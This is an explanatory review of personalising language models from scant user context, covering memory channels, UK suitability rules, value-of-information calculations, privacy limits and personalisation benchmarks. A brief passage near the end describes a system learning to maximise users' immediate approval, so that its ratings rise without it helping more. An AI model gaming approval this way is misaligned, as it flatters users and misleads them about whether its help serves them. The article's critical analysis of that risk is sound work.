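# Personalising general-purpose language models from limited user context: why it is hard and what it risks

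## What a language model can know about the person typing

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. ChatGPT, Claude and similar assistants are each built on such a model and used by millions of people. Personalisation means adapting the model's answers to an individual user, based on information the system has or infers about them. User context is the information about the user that reaches the model, which can come from the current question, past chats, saved notes or connected files. It is often only a sentence or two long.

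Suppose someone types "How should I invest 10,000 pounds?" and nothing else. A good answer depends on the person's debts, plans, age and knowledge of investing, and the question contains none of these.

If the person has debts, that alone may determine the answer. *Should you invest?*, a guide for new investors from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the United Kingdom, puts paying off credit cards and payday loans ahead of any investment, because the interest on them usually far exceeds what an investment earns. The next priority is an emergency fund of three to six months' outgoings. For a household that spends 2,500 pounds a month, that is 7,500 to 15,000 pounds, so the fund alone could use up the money. The person's plans matter as much. *Should you start investing?*, from the consumer organisation Which?, recommends cash savings to people who want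 to buy a home within five years, and suggests that people saving for retirement consider paying more into a pension. Age matters for pension contributions because a saver of 30 cannot withdraw the money for decades, while a saver of 60 can. Knowledge of investing is also relevant, since the FCA warns beginners off high-risk investments and suggests that even experienced investors limit them to a tenth of their assets.

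In Britain, the FCA's *COBS 9A Suitability (MiFID and insurance-based investment products provisions)* requires a firm that gives investment advice to first learn the client's income, assets and regular commitments, ability to bear losses, experience with investments, attitude to risk, purpose and time horizon. A firm that lacks the required information must not recommend an investment. The six-word question gives a language model one sum of money and does not show whether it is all the person has.

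A chatbot can still give a useful generic answer that lists conditions, such as "if you have card debt, repay it" or "if you need the money soon, keep it in cash". The user then has to work out which conditions apply. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well such answers serve different people. They put general questions about money and health to three leading models of 2025, and had professionals in those fields invent clients of low, medium and high vulnerability, each described by 14 factors such as age, income, debt, savings and family situation. Another model then rated the safety of every answer from 1 to 7, once for an unspecified user and once with a client's profile in view. Answers that scored about 5 for an unspecified user scored about 3 for the most vulnerable clients and 5 or 6 for the least vulnerable.

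Kempermann and colleagues also tested whether answers improve when users say more about themselves. For example, they asked whether to pay off debt or invest, first with no personal details, then with the user's income, then with debts and savings added, and finally with family situation and health as well. Including all five facts raised the scores for highly vulnerable clients from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the scores given without considering the client. Poor choice of facts does not explain the shortfall, because on financial themes an average of 3.75 of the five facts that ordinary users said they would mention were also in the professionals' top five. The size of the gap is less reliable than its direction, because the researchers did not check the ratings against human experts and their instructions allowed the judging model to take a point off for highly vulnerable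 users, which is as much as the gap that remained.

### How information about a user reaches the model

Everyone who uses a given model ordinarily uses the same weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine how the model turns input into output. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, express the difference that personalisation makes in terms of probabilities. An ordinary model assigns the next word wₜ a probability that depends on the words before it:

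p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

In a personalised model the probability also depends on the user, Uᵢ:

p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, Uᵢ)

When all users share the same model weights, nothing inside the model corresponds to Uᵢ. A developer can supply it by adding information about the user to the model's context, or by training a separate version of the model for that user. Nearly all chatbot personalisation uses the first method.

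The preceding words have to fit into the context window, the amount of text that a model can process at once. Small windows used to be an obstacle. By 2024, as Kirk and colleagues note, Google DeepMind had extended the window to 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words), which leaves ample room for a whole user profile. But a larger window does not tell the model any more about a user who has typed only a six-word question.

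The model also carries nothing over from one chat to the next. It appears to remember within a single chat because the software sends the earlier messages, or a summary of them, along with each new one. Sampson and Bogen (2025), in *It's (Getting) Personal*, a brief for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil-liberties organisation, explain that information held only in the window is not normally kept for a new session. The company may keep a log of the old chat, and may later train on it, but the model cannot consult that log unless software puts text from it back into the window. The product feature called "memory" is software that does this. Without it, a user who mentions a credit-card debt on Monday and asks about the 10,000 pounds in a new chat on Thursday will get an answer that takes no account of the debt.

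Most of the methods that Sampson and Bogen describe fit into five channels.

| Channel | What reaches the model | Who supplies it | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The current message, attached files and earlier messages in the same chat | The user | Almost everything, except summaries that the software makes of a long chat |
| Standing instructions | Text that accompanies every message, including the system prompt, saved preferences and account details such as age or location | Partly the provider, partly the user | The user's own entries; the software adds the rest behind the scenes |
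| Memory | Facts or summaries from earlier chats | The user, by asking the system to save something, or software that picks out details unasked | In some products, a list of entries that the user can delete |
| Connected accounts | Records from email, shops, banks or files | Other services, once the user grants access | The connection, but not always which records went into an answer |
| User-specific weights | No text; further training on one person's data alters the model itself | The developer, using that person's records | No readable account of what the training changed |

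The system prompt is text that the provider or the software places before the conversation. A provider may use the same one for everybody, and many providers also let users add a few lines about their work or preferred tone. Connected accounts depend on retrieval, in which software looks up relevant records and adds them to the prompt. User-specific weights are rare. According to Sampson and Bogen, developers mostly use further training to adapt a model to a field or a group of customers.

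Mistakes are more likely to be corrected when users can see what a system has stored about them. Someone who finds "has credit-card debt" in a list of saved memories can delete it after paying off the card. Some systems instead condense a user's behaviour into a long string of numbers. Sampson and Bogen point out that it is hard to tell which characteristics these numbers capture, let alone to let the user change them. In British investment advice, the FCA requires a firm with a continuing client relationship to keep its information about the client up to date, and does not let it rely on information that is manifestly out of date.

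### What one service can see

Personalisation is much older than chatbots. Online shops, search engines and social networks have long used recommender systems to choose products or posts for each visitor. These systems learn mainly from behaviour, such as clicks, purchases and viewing time, and compare each person with others who behaved similarly. Visitors don't have to describe themselves. For example, a shop's system can record that a customer has started buying nappies even if the customer never mentions a baby.

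A stand-alone chatbot works from text that its user chose to type. One sentence can convey more than a hundred clicks do, including reasons and intentions that no purchase record contains. But people include only what the task seems to require, so someone who asks for help with a cover letter mentions their career but not their mortgage. Recommender systems also have incomplete data, since users can rate only what the system has already shown them, but these systems accumulate records of behaviour whether or not users think it relevant.

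Platform-limited context is the part of a person's life that one service has data on. For a stand-alone chatbot, that is mostly what the person has typed into it. A bank has records of the person's salary and rent, but perhaps not of a credit card from another bank. Connecting accounts gives a service more context, and providers now encourage it. Chen (2026) reports in *Claude Personal Finance vs. ChatGPT Finances* that both assistants offer to look into users' bank accounts, under different privacy settings. For the person with 10,000 pounds, this could fill in much of the FCA's list, including income, regular commitments and some of the debts. It would not show that the person hopes to buy a flat in three years, or would lie awake if the investment fell by a fifth.

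Personalisation overlaps with profiling when software guesses things about a user that it cannot see. Article 4 of the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, in particular to analyse or predict things such as health, economic situation, preferences and behaviour. In *What is automated individual decision making and profiling*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, adds three points that matter for chatbots: a profile is itself new personal data about the individual, people often cannot see the profiling happen, and the result always has a margin of error.

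When a user writes "I owe 4,000 pounds on a credit card" and a chatbot suggests repaying it, the chatbot is using a fact the user offered. Software makes a profile if it searches months of chats and labels the same user "bad with money". This label is a user attribute, a statement about the user that the system treats as lasting, and it may affect answers about jobs or housing long after the debt is gone.

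### The origin of the debate

In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release and before its users could give it lasting memories, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) argued in *Personalisation within bounds* that personalised language models were coming and that rules for them should be set beforehand. They objected that developers, who adjust a model's behaviour using people's ratings of its answers, typically relied on fewer than 100 paid raters, most of them in the United States. In one project, five contractors supplied half of the data. The default answers were therefore already fitted to the raters rather than to the person using the model.

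Kirk and colleagues distinguished three things a model might adapt to: the user's values, style preferences and circumstances. Answering the investment question mainly requires knowing the user's circumstances. A request for shorter answers expresses a style preference, which reveals little about the user. Adapting to values is the most contentious, because a model that adopts its user's outlook may only repeat it back.

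Their list of benefits and risks, in the version of 2024, sets most benefits beside a related risk.

| Level | Benefit | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Efficiency: fewer prompts to reach a result | Effort: unpaid work in giving feedback |
| Individual | Usefulness: answers that fit the user's needs | Dependency: over-reliance and addiction |
| Individual | Respect for values: room for different beliefs and cultures | Bias reinforcement: the user's existing opinions grow stronger |
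| Individual | Autonomy: more control over the model's behaviour | Essentialism and profiling: sorting people into categories without their consent |
| Individual | Empathy and companionship | Anthropomorphism: treating the system as human and confiding in it |
| Individual | — | Privacy: more personal data in more hands |
| Society | Inclusion and accessibility | Unequal access |
| Society | Diversity and representation | Polarisation |
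| Society | Democratisation and participation | Malicious use, such as fraud or targeted persuasion |
| Society | Labour productivity | Labour displacement |
| Society | — | Environmental harm from extra training, storage and use |

In many of the pairs, the benefit and the risk come from the same mechanism. Kirk and colleagues give the example of an assistant that stores a user's budget and tolerance for risk. It is useful because it holds these sensitive facts, and the user may rely on it more as it becomes more useful. Respecting a user's values involves a similar trade-off. When asked what a wedding looks like, an early OpenAI system favoured Western and American customs. A model that adapted to the user's culture could avoid this, but it would first have to learn or assume what that culture is.

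Kirk and colleagues warned that when a system has little information about someone, it may rely on data from similar users or draw conclusions from fragments. They cited research software that treated the remark "I miss my mum" as a sign that the speaker values benevolence, and a parent's insistence that a daughter sleep in her own bed as a sign of valuing power and conformity. Asking users directly avoids some of this guesswork but takes up their time. It may also narrow what they see, since Kirk and colleagues expect explicit ratings to reinforce people's existing selections more than implicit signals do.

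The bounds in the title have three tiers. The law prohibits some personalisation for everybody, such as adapting a model to produce child abuse material. Providers then set their own limits, which may differ on political content, for instance, and users decide the rest, including style and reading level. The scheme is more useful for limiting harmful output than for deciding how much a provider may learn about a willing user who only wants better advice.

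Kirk and colleagues built their list largely by analogy with social media, recommender systems and earlier language models. The entries are predictions, made when there were few personalised assistants to study, and they are not ranked by likelihood or severity. They raise the questions of whether more context produces better answers and how collecting that context might harm the people it describes.

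## How much a few messages can reveal in theory

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, can be used to calculate the value of a few words about a user. Suppose, as a simple example, that 30% of the people who ask a chatbot about pensions are experts and 70% are beginners. The chatbot can answer in technical or plain language, and the usefulness of each answer, scored from 0 to 1, depends on whether the reader is an expert or a beginner.

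| Answer | Usefulness to an expert | Usefulness to a beginner |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | 1 | 0.2 |
| Plain | 0.4 | 1 |

The shares of 30% and 70% are the prior, the probabilities of the two types before the system has any information from this user. The expected usefulness of an answer is its average usefulness across the two types, weighted by their probabilities. A plain answer scores 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.82 and a technical one 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44, so a system with no information about the user should answer plainly. A system with complete information about every user's type would score 1, an improvement of 0.18.

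Now suppose that jargon appears in 60% of experts' prompts and 10% of beginners'. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, the probability that applies once the system has seen the prompt:

P(expert | jargon) = (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.72

| Prompt | Share of prompts | Probability of an expert | Technical answer scores | Plain answer scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With jargon | 25% | 72% | 0.776 | 0.568 |
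| Without jargon | 75% | 16% | 0.328 | 0.904 |

If the system answers technically only when it sees jargon, it scores 0.25 × 0.776 + 0.75 × 0.904 = 0.872. One cue in one message therefore raises the score by 0.052, out of a possible 0.18. The average score for experts rises from 0.4 to 0.76, but the average for beginners falls from 1 to 0.92, because one beginner in ten uses jargon and gets an answer that is hard to follow.

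A cue has value only if it changes the answer. In this example, the technical answer becomes the better choice once the probability that the user is an expert passes 4/7, or about 57%. If jargon appeared in 40% of experts' prompts and 20% of beginners', seeing it would raise that probability from 30% to only 46%, so the system would still give the plain answer.

### When a clarifying question is worth its cost

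Instead of guessing, the system could ask how familiar the user is with pensions. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give a rule for this choice. Let b(θ) be the probability that the user's hidden goals are θ, and let V(b) be the expected usefulness of the best answer under those probabilities. The value of a question q is

VoI(q) = Σ p(y | q, b) V(b_y) − V(b)

where the sum runs over the possible replies y, and b_y is the posterior after reply y. The system should ask only if this value exceeds the cost of the question in the user's time and effort.

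In the pension example, an honest reply to the question raises the score to 1. That is a gain of 1 − 0.776 = 0.224 when the prompt contains jargon and 1 − 0.904 = 0.096 when it doesn't. If the burden of being asked takes 0.1 off the score, the system should ask only the people who used jargon. That policy scores 0.903 on average, compared with 0.9 for asking everyone and 0.872 for asking nobody.

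The value of a question also grows with the stakes. Dong and colleagues gave a correct guess 1 point in an animal-guessing game and 10 points in medical diagnosis, so the same uncertainty justified more questions about an illness than about an animal. In simulated guessing, diagnosis, flight-booking and shopping tasks, their rule did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

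Many other systems ask the question that would most reduce their uncertainty, and stop when they are confident enough. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, object that such a system may favour a question whose answer has no bearing on the task. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) gives a general version of this point, that a reply can have positive information value only if it changes the system's beliefs, what the user has authorised, or the value of an action. Authorisation is included because "May I look at your bank records?" can be worth asking even if the reply reveals nothing about the user's preferences.

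Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also allow for users who correct a bad answer without being asked. Suppose reading an unsuitable answer and requesting another lowers the score by 0.2. After a prompt with jargon, the system can answer technically at once, and only the 28% who are beginners will need to object. The expected score is 1 − 0.28 × 0.2 = 0.944, higher than the 0.9 from asking first. Their method has a language model generate possibilities for what the user wants and how the user would reply, then compares asking with acting. In simulated household tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model specially trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many. When simulated users could correct answers, the method often calculated no benefit from asking.

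Relying on corrections works only if the user notices the mistake and can still undo it. A beginner will notice an answer full of jargon, but someone with high-interest credit card debt who receives confident advice to invest 10,000 pounds may not notice anything wrong.

### A general limit on the gain

The pension figures are invented, but one limit holds for any number of user types and answers. It uses mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Write U for the user's preference type and C for the context that the system sees. For each context c, compare the posterior P_c with the prior P using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

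D(P_c ‖ P) = Σ P_c(u) ln (P_c(u) / P(u))

The mutual information I(C;U) is the average of this divergence over all contexts. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and an honest reply to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question carries 0.69 nats. If usefulness always lies between 0 and 1, then

expected gain from context ≤ √(2 I(C;U))

The proof starts from a single context c and the best answer for it. A system without the context could have given the same answer, so the gain from c is at most the difference between that answer's expected usefulness under P_c and under P. Since usefulness stays between 0 and 1, this difference cannot exceed the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that P_c and P assign to any event. Pinsker's inequality, which *Online Assortment and Price Optimization Under Contextual Choice Models* (2025) states in this form, limits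 that distance in turn:

total variation distance ≤ √(D(P_c ‖ P) / 2)

The last step is to average over contexts. By Jensen's inequality, an average of square roots is never larger than the square root of the average, so the expected gain is at most √(I(C;U)/2). This is half the limit above, √(2 I(C;U)), so that limit holds. *Thompson Sampling for Stochastic Bandits with Noisy Contexts* (2024) uses a similar argument to limit the losses of an algorithm that learns from imperfect context, and reaches a bound of the looser form.

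The jargon cue carries 0.133 nats of information. It raises the score by 0.052, while the tighter bound allows a gain of up to 0.258 and the looser one 0.515. In other cases the tighter bound is almost exact. For example, suppose two equally common types of user want different answers, and each answer scores 1 for the type that wants it and 0 for the other. A cue that is right 60% of the time carries 0.020 nats and raises the score from 0.5 to 0.6, a gain of 0.1, and the tighter bound allows 0.1003. The weaker jargon cue, found in 40% of experts' prompts and 20% of beginners', carries slightly more information (0.021 nats) but doesn't raise the score.

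The limit rules out a large gain from context that reveals almost nothing relevant, but it does not imply that good personalisation needs a lot of data. A gain of 0.1 requires at least 0.02 nats of information, about 3% of what one evenly balanced yes-or-no reply can carry. *Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026) describes a related limit, the "observation ceiling", under which a system's actions cannot carry more information about the user's situation than its history of that user does. A more capable model can make better use of the history, for example by recognising subtler signs of expertise, but it cannot recover a fact that the history gives no evidence of.

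### When useful information is also sensitive

The bound applies only to the preference that affects the answer. Learning that preference reduces the user's privacy if the preference is correlated with a sensitive trait, or if the context also reveals such a trait.

Suppose that 22% of pension experts and 22% of beginners have diabetes. Learning that a user is a pension expert then reveals nothing about whether they have diabetes. Suppose instead that the topic is insulin, and that half of the experts and a tenth of the beginners have diabetes. The overall share is still 22%, but a user's jargon raises the probability that they have diabetes to 39%, assuming that jargon is linked to the illness only through expertise. A direct question that identifies the user as an expert raises it to 50%, so the question that improves the answer also reveals more about the user's health.

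Context can also reveal more than the task requires. A user might write, "I'm new to pensions, and my cancer has come back." The first half is enough for software to choose plain language, so it could leave the diagnosis in the second half out of that decision.

This kind of separation is not always possible, because the useful fact can itself be health information. *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that looks up medical information to account for allergies when it recommends a restaurant, although the user may not expect or want that.

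Zhong, Assaad and Sreekumar (2026), in *Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy*, examine when a summary of someone's data can help predict a useful fact, such as a preference, while revealing nothing about a sensitive trait. When the data can take finitely many values, this is possible only if probability can be shifted among those values in a way that changes the odds of the useful fact but not those of the trait. No such shift exists if a system observes only a yes-or-no preference that is correlated with the trait, so any informative summary reveals something about the trait. Richer data may allow such a shift, but finding it requires the joint probabilities of the data, the preference and the trait, which a chatbot provider could only estimate.

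*Shuffle and Joint Differential Privacy for Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits* (2026) shows that differential privacy, a guarantee that one person's data can barely change a system's output, also caps mutual information. Capping how much an answer may reflect about its own user in this way also limits the benefit of personalisation.

### How many choices a system needs to see

Real users differ in more than expertise, and a system may have to learn their preferences from the choices they make. In *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025), a model writes a pool of candidate answers and the user chooses between two at a time. The method describes each answer by a list of numerical features and assumes that the user gives each feature a fixed weight. It also assumes that the user is more likely to choose the answer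 with the higher weighted total, and that this likelihood grows with the gap between the two totals.

At each step, the method keeps every set of weights that is still plausible given the user's choices. It pits the current favourite against the answer that could beat it by the most under any of those weights. It stops when no rival could be better by more than a small tolerance. With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of comparisons τ satisfies

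τ ≤ O(Ω K² log(Ω K²)), where Ω = S² κ (d + log(1/δ)) / max(ε, Δ)²

K is the number of candidates, d is the number of features, and S is a limit on the size of the weights. κ is a constant from the choice model, ε is the tolerance, and Δ is the smallest difference in value between any two candidates. O means "up to a constant factor".

The formula guarantees that the questioning will end, but not that it will end soon. For a pool of 20 answers, K² is 400, although the pool contains only 190 pairs. When Δ is larger than the tolerance, halving Δ roughly quadruples the bound, because it takes many more choices to detect a slight preference reliably. In tests with simulated users, the version that the theorem covers reached the cap of 199 comparisons before finishing, except at loose tolerances.

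Pădurean and colleagues therefore recommend a faster version, which the theorem does not cover. It treats every choice as free of error and permanently discards any weights that contradict one. With simulated users, it needed about 20 comparisons for text and 49 for images, and its chosen text answers beat the model's standard answer at least 96% of the time. Even 20 comparisons is a lot to ask of someone who wants to know what to cook tonight. Some effort is unavoidable, though, because even halving the remaining answers with each choice takes more than four choices on average to find the favourite among 20 equally likely answers.

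### What other users can teach the system

A system with many users can learn what makes answers differ from everyone's choices, and then needs to estimate only how much each person cares about each difference. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, analyses this arrangement. The value of answer a to user i, for prompt x, is

Rᵢ(x, a) = ⟨λᵢ, φ(x, a)⟩

where φ lists features that all users share, λᵢ holds that user's weights, and the brackets mean "multiply each feature by its weight and add up". Kang measures regret, the total value lost over time because the system's top choice was not the user's best answer.

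The central condition is user diversity, which means that the users' weights must together cover every direction in the shared features that could change which answer is best. If everyone who likes technical answers also likes long ones to the same degree, their choices cannot be used to separate the effects of the two features. Kang proves that when the condition holds, a simple learner that always acts on its latest estimate has constant regret, meaning that its total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs. When the condition fails, the regret of every learner in a broad class grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds.

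The proof assumes a finite set of users, a bounded family of possible preference models, and a best answer that beats every alternative by a fixed margin for each user and prompt. Because of this margin, two models that predict nearly the same choices must recommend the same answers, so it is hard to see how diversity could fail while the other assumptions hold. Kang's companion theorem, for choices collected in advance, also gets its fast rate without assuming diversity. The practical importance of diversity is therefore less certain than the contrast between constant and logarithmic regret suggests.

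The constant can also be large. Kang simulated ten users whose preferences met the condition, in three runs of 400,000 rounds. Even in the run where mistakes stopped earliest, the last one came at round 102,781, after more than 10,000 choices per user. The theorem describes a service that runs for a very long time, and has little bearing on someone's first five messages.

### Preferences that no history can teach

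Both results so far rely on past choices being informative about new ones. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, ask when that is true. They study alignment in general rather than individual users, but the argument carries over to a single person's tastes. A reward function marks each answer to each prompt as good or bad. The learner knows a family of possible reward functions that includes the true one, and sees prompts with several answers, each correctly marked as good or bad. It must then pick a good answer to a new prompt from new candidates.

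The alignment dimension of a family of reward functions is the length of the longest list of items the family can "shatter", where each item is a prompt with two answers. The family shatters a list of d items if, for each of the 2ᵈ ways to pick one answer per item, some reward function in the family accepts the picked answers and rejects the others. Hanneke and colleagues prove that a family is learnable if and only if its alignment dimension is finite.

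Every learner fails when the dimension is infinite. To see why, suppose a coin toss decides which answer in each pair is good. A learner that has seen m prompts with k answers each has information about at most mk pairs. In a shattered list of more than 4mk² pairs, a new set of k candidates avoids all the pairs it has seen with probability at least 3/4. Whatever the learner then picks is bad half the time, so its average error is at least 3/8. When the dimension is infinite, a long enough list exists for any amount of data.

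The same calculation shows that a learner given ten prompts with two marked answers each will fail on some preferences in the family if the family's dimension is above 160. If a person's taste in each topic were unrelated to their taste in every other, their preferences would be like this, and a chatbot could learn nothing about their next request from a year of chats.

However, a system does not always need to learn a user's tastes, even when they are complicated. Hanneke and colleagues describe a family of tastes in which one answer to every prompt is always good, while whether the other is good varies without any pattern. This family has an alignment dimension of zero. A generic answer is good enough here, because the system can give the answer that is always good whenever it is available, without any data about the user.

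### What happens when the assumptions fail

All these results are based on the assumption that preferences are stable. Pădurean and colleagues defend this assumption for short sessions on one task, where people usually know what they want. It is harder to defend for saved memories. Suppose a system has labelled a user who asks about pensions as a beginner, and each month there is a 5% chance that a beginner becomes an expert. After 17 months, the user is more likely to need the technical answer, so a system that still relies on the label will be wrong more often than right. Talebirad and colleagues cite a chatbot trial lasting several weeks in which users first wanted ideas for things to do and later wanted help with planning, tracking and motivation.

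Learning from other people also requires that a cue mean the same thing for everyone. The pension system gives technical answers to people who use jargon because only 10% of beginners use it. On another service, 40% of beginners might use jargon, perhaps because they copy phrases from their pension provider's letters. If the system kept the rule that suited its original users, its average score would fall to 0.704, well below the 0.82 it would get without personalisation, by answering everyone plainly.

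Asking is less useful when users reply dishonestly or carelessly. If one reply in five to the question about expertise is wrong, the question's value after a prompt with jargon falls from 0.224 to 0.093, which is less than the 0.1 penalty for asking. After a prompt without jargon, the question is worth nothing, because even the reply "I'm an expert" raises the probability that the user is an expert to only 43%. Users may also withhold corrections. In the trial that Talebirad and colleagues cite, some were reluctant to criticise the chatbot.

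Pădurean and colleagues tested their fast method, which assumes error-free choices, in a study with 960 paid participants. Among people who followed their own tastes in food, the method's suggestion after ten comparisons beat the standard answer in 86% of sessions, compared with 77% when the system chose pairs at random. For images, the figures after 20 comparisons were 82% and 79%, a difference that could be due to chance. When participants played an assigned character, the method's suggestion won in 90% of sessions. Real tastes in images may be less consistent than a written character's, or the features may describe them less well.

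Even consistent choices may not show what benefits the user. Talebirad and colleagues distinguish a person's immediate approval from their later judgement of whether the help did any good. A system can observe the approval but usually not the later judgement, and if it learns to maximise approval, its ratings may rise without it helping more. In the pension example, a beginner might enjoy being treated as an expert and still choose the wrong pension.

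## Benchmark tests with simulated users

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a common method of scoring. A benchmark for personalisation needs users whose preferences the researchers already know, and the easiest way to get such users is to invent them. A language model writes a description of a person, including preferences such as avoiding grassy parks because of hay fever. It then writes chats in which the person reveals those preferences, openly or in passing. The researchers give the chats to the model under test, ask it a question relevant to one of those preferences, and check whether the answer fits. In some benchmarks, a language model also plays the person during the test and replies to questions.

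### How a system adapts to a user's history

Suppose someone who has used a chatbot for a year asks where to go for a walk this weekend. Months ago, the same person asked for help with an email apologising for leaving a picnic early because of hay fever. A system can use that email through retrieval, a profile summary or an adapter.

Retrieval leaves the history unchanged and searches it for each question. Software splits the history into pieces, such as single messages, and scores how well each piece matches the question, either by counting shared words or by comparing lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each text. It then adds the best few matches to the prompt. This gives the model the user's exact words, but the search can miss relevant messages that have little in common with the question, such as an email about a picnic when the question is about a walk.

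With a profile summary, a model works through the history in chunks before any question arrives and rewrites a short text about the user after each chunk. If Cᵢ is the i-th chunk and Mᵢ is the summary after it, then

Mᵢ = f(Cᵢ, Mᵢ₋₁)

where f is the language model. When a question comes, the model answers from the latest summary alone. Users can read such a summary and correct it. But the model has to decide what to keep without knowing what the user will ask, and if it drops the hay fever, no later answer can take account of it.

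An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains on one user's data while the original weights stay fixed. The usual technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), replaces a weight matrix W₀ with W₀ + AB, where A and B are two narrow matrices. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while A and B at a width of 8 hold 65,536 together. The training examples come from the user's documents. For example, the developer might train the model to produce the subject line that the user gave an old email. An adapter can pick up habits of style that are hard to describe, but a single remark, such as a mention of hay fever, provides very little training data.

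### An early comparison on real documents

*Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Salemi and Zamani, 2025) tested retrieval against adapters on LaMP, a benchmark built from real people's documents. LaMP's seven tasks ask a model to reproduce what a person actually wrote or chose. Salemi and Zamani used one older model, Flan-T5-XXL, limited to 512 tokens of input, and trained a separate adapter for each test user. The table gives each method's best result on four of the tasks. Word overlap measures how many words the model's text shares with the person's.

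| Task | Measure | No personalisation | Adapter | Retrieval | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify an author's citation | Accuracy | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.672 | 0.671 |
| Tag a film | Accuracy | 0.359 | 0.360 | 0.430 | 0.431 |
| Write an email's subject line | Word overlap | 0.335 | 0.343 | 0.433 | 0.437 |
| Write a research paper's title | Word overlap | 0.478 | 0.478 | 0.483 | 0.481 |

Averaged over all seven tasks, retrieval improved on the unpersonalised model by 14.92%, adapters by 1.07%, and the two together by 15.98%. Neither method helped much with generating paper titles, probably because the abstract in the prompt already determines most of the title.

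The amount of data per user helps explain why adapters did so little. In five of the seven tasks, they were more likely to help people who had more documents. Retrieval was, overall, more likely to help people who had fewer, which Salemi and Zamani attribute to the difficulty of finding relevant items in a large collection. Their analysis counted only whether each person's results got better or worse and left out people whose results did not change, so it doesn't show how many documents an adapter needs. The average user had between 16 documents (tweets) and 205 (news articles), depending on the task, while someone new to a chatbot has none.

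Adapters also need more storage. One adapter for this model takes up 55 megabytes, so storing one for each of a million users would take 55 terabytes. That is still far less than the 45,000 terabytes needed for full copies of the model.

### Adapting from one example

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs*, try to make adapters work for people with almost no history. Their method, LatentPersonal, first trains one adapter on many users. For a new user u, the change to the weights is

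ΔWᵤ = B diag(zᵤ) A

A and B are the same for everyone. A small network computes zᵤ, a short list of numbers, from the new user's examples. Each number sets how strongly one of the shared adjustments applies to that person. Kang likewise divides preferences into shared features and personal weights. The method therefore needs only one example from the new user, but it needs many examples from other people beforehand. Computing zᵤ from one example takes about 0.02 seconds, compared with 0.37 seconds for training an ordinary adapter.

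Chen and colleagues measured how well the content of answers suited each user, mainly with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024. On HiCUPID, a set of conversations with a personal assistant, their method raised the score from 3.57 to 5.95 with one example. Pasting the same example into the prompt raised it only to 3.85. An ordinary adapter reached 5.57, so most of the gain did not depend on the new method. Some of it may not depend on the user either, since training can also teach a model the kind of answer that scores well on a dataset. But scores fell when Chen and colleagues gave the model another user's zᵤ or the average one, so at least part of the gain depends on the user.

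The gain was much smaller on PRISM, which contains real people's conversations with language models and their ratings of the answers. One example raised the score from 4.18 to 4.28. Eight examples raised it to 5.79, but pasting those eight into the prompt raised it slightly more, to 5.84.

### Preferences that users only imply

Most people reveal their preferences while asking for help with something else, as in the email about the picnic, rather than by supplying examples of the answers they want. *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) builds a benchmark around this, with 1,000 invented people who have more than 20,000 preferences between them. OpenAI's GPT-5 turned each preference into a short conversation that reveals it indirectly, for instance through a request to polish an email or translate a message. The researchers joined these conversations into histories of up to 32,000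 tokens, and added unrelated chats about coding and mathematics to make 128,000-token versions.

The benchmark has 5,000 questions. In the multiple-choice version, all four answers are reasonable but only one suits the user, so random guessing would score 25%. Automatic filters removed questions that a model could answer without the history or that had other faults, leaving only about 30% of the candidates.

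The GPT-5 variants of 2025 scored 40–55%. Averages over all six OpenAI models in the test show which preferences they got wrong most often.

| Preference | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fits a stereotype of the person's background | 48.9% |
| Neutral | 41.6% |
| Defies the stereotype | 33.0% |
| Stays the same | 40.1% |
| Changes during the history | 35.4% |
| Belongs to the user | 42.1% |
| Belongs to someone else in the chats | 17.5% |

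The drop from 48.9% to 33.0% suggests that the models partly answered for a typical person of the user's background. They did worst for people with unexpected tastes, who have the most to gain from a system that goes by what they have said. The score for other people's preferences is lower than guessing would give. If a user asks for help with a dinner invitation to a vegetarian sister, a model that mistakes the sister's preference for the user's may later recommend vegetarian restaurants to the user. However, scores for other people's preferences varied by about 12 percentage points, and those for changing preferences by more than 10, so the five-point drop for changing preferences is weak evidence.

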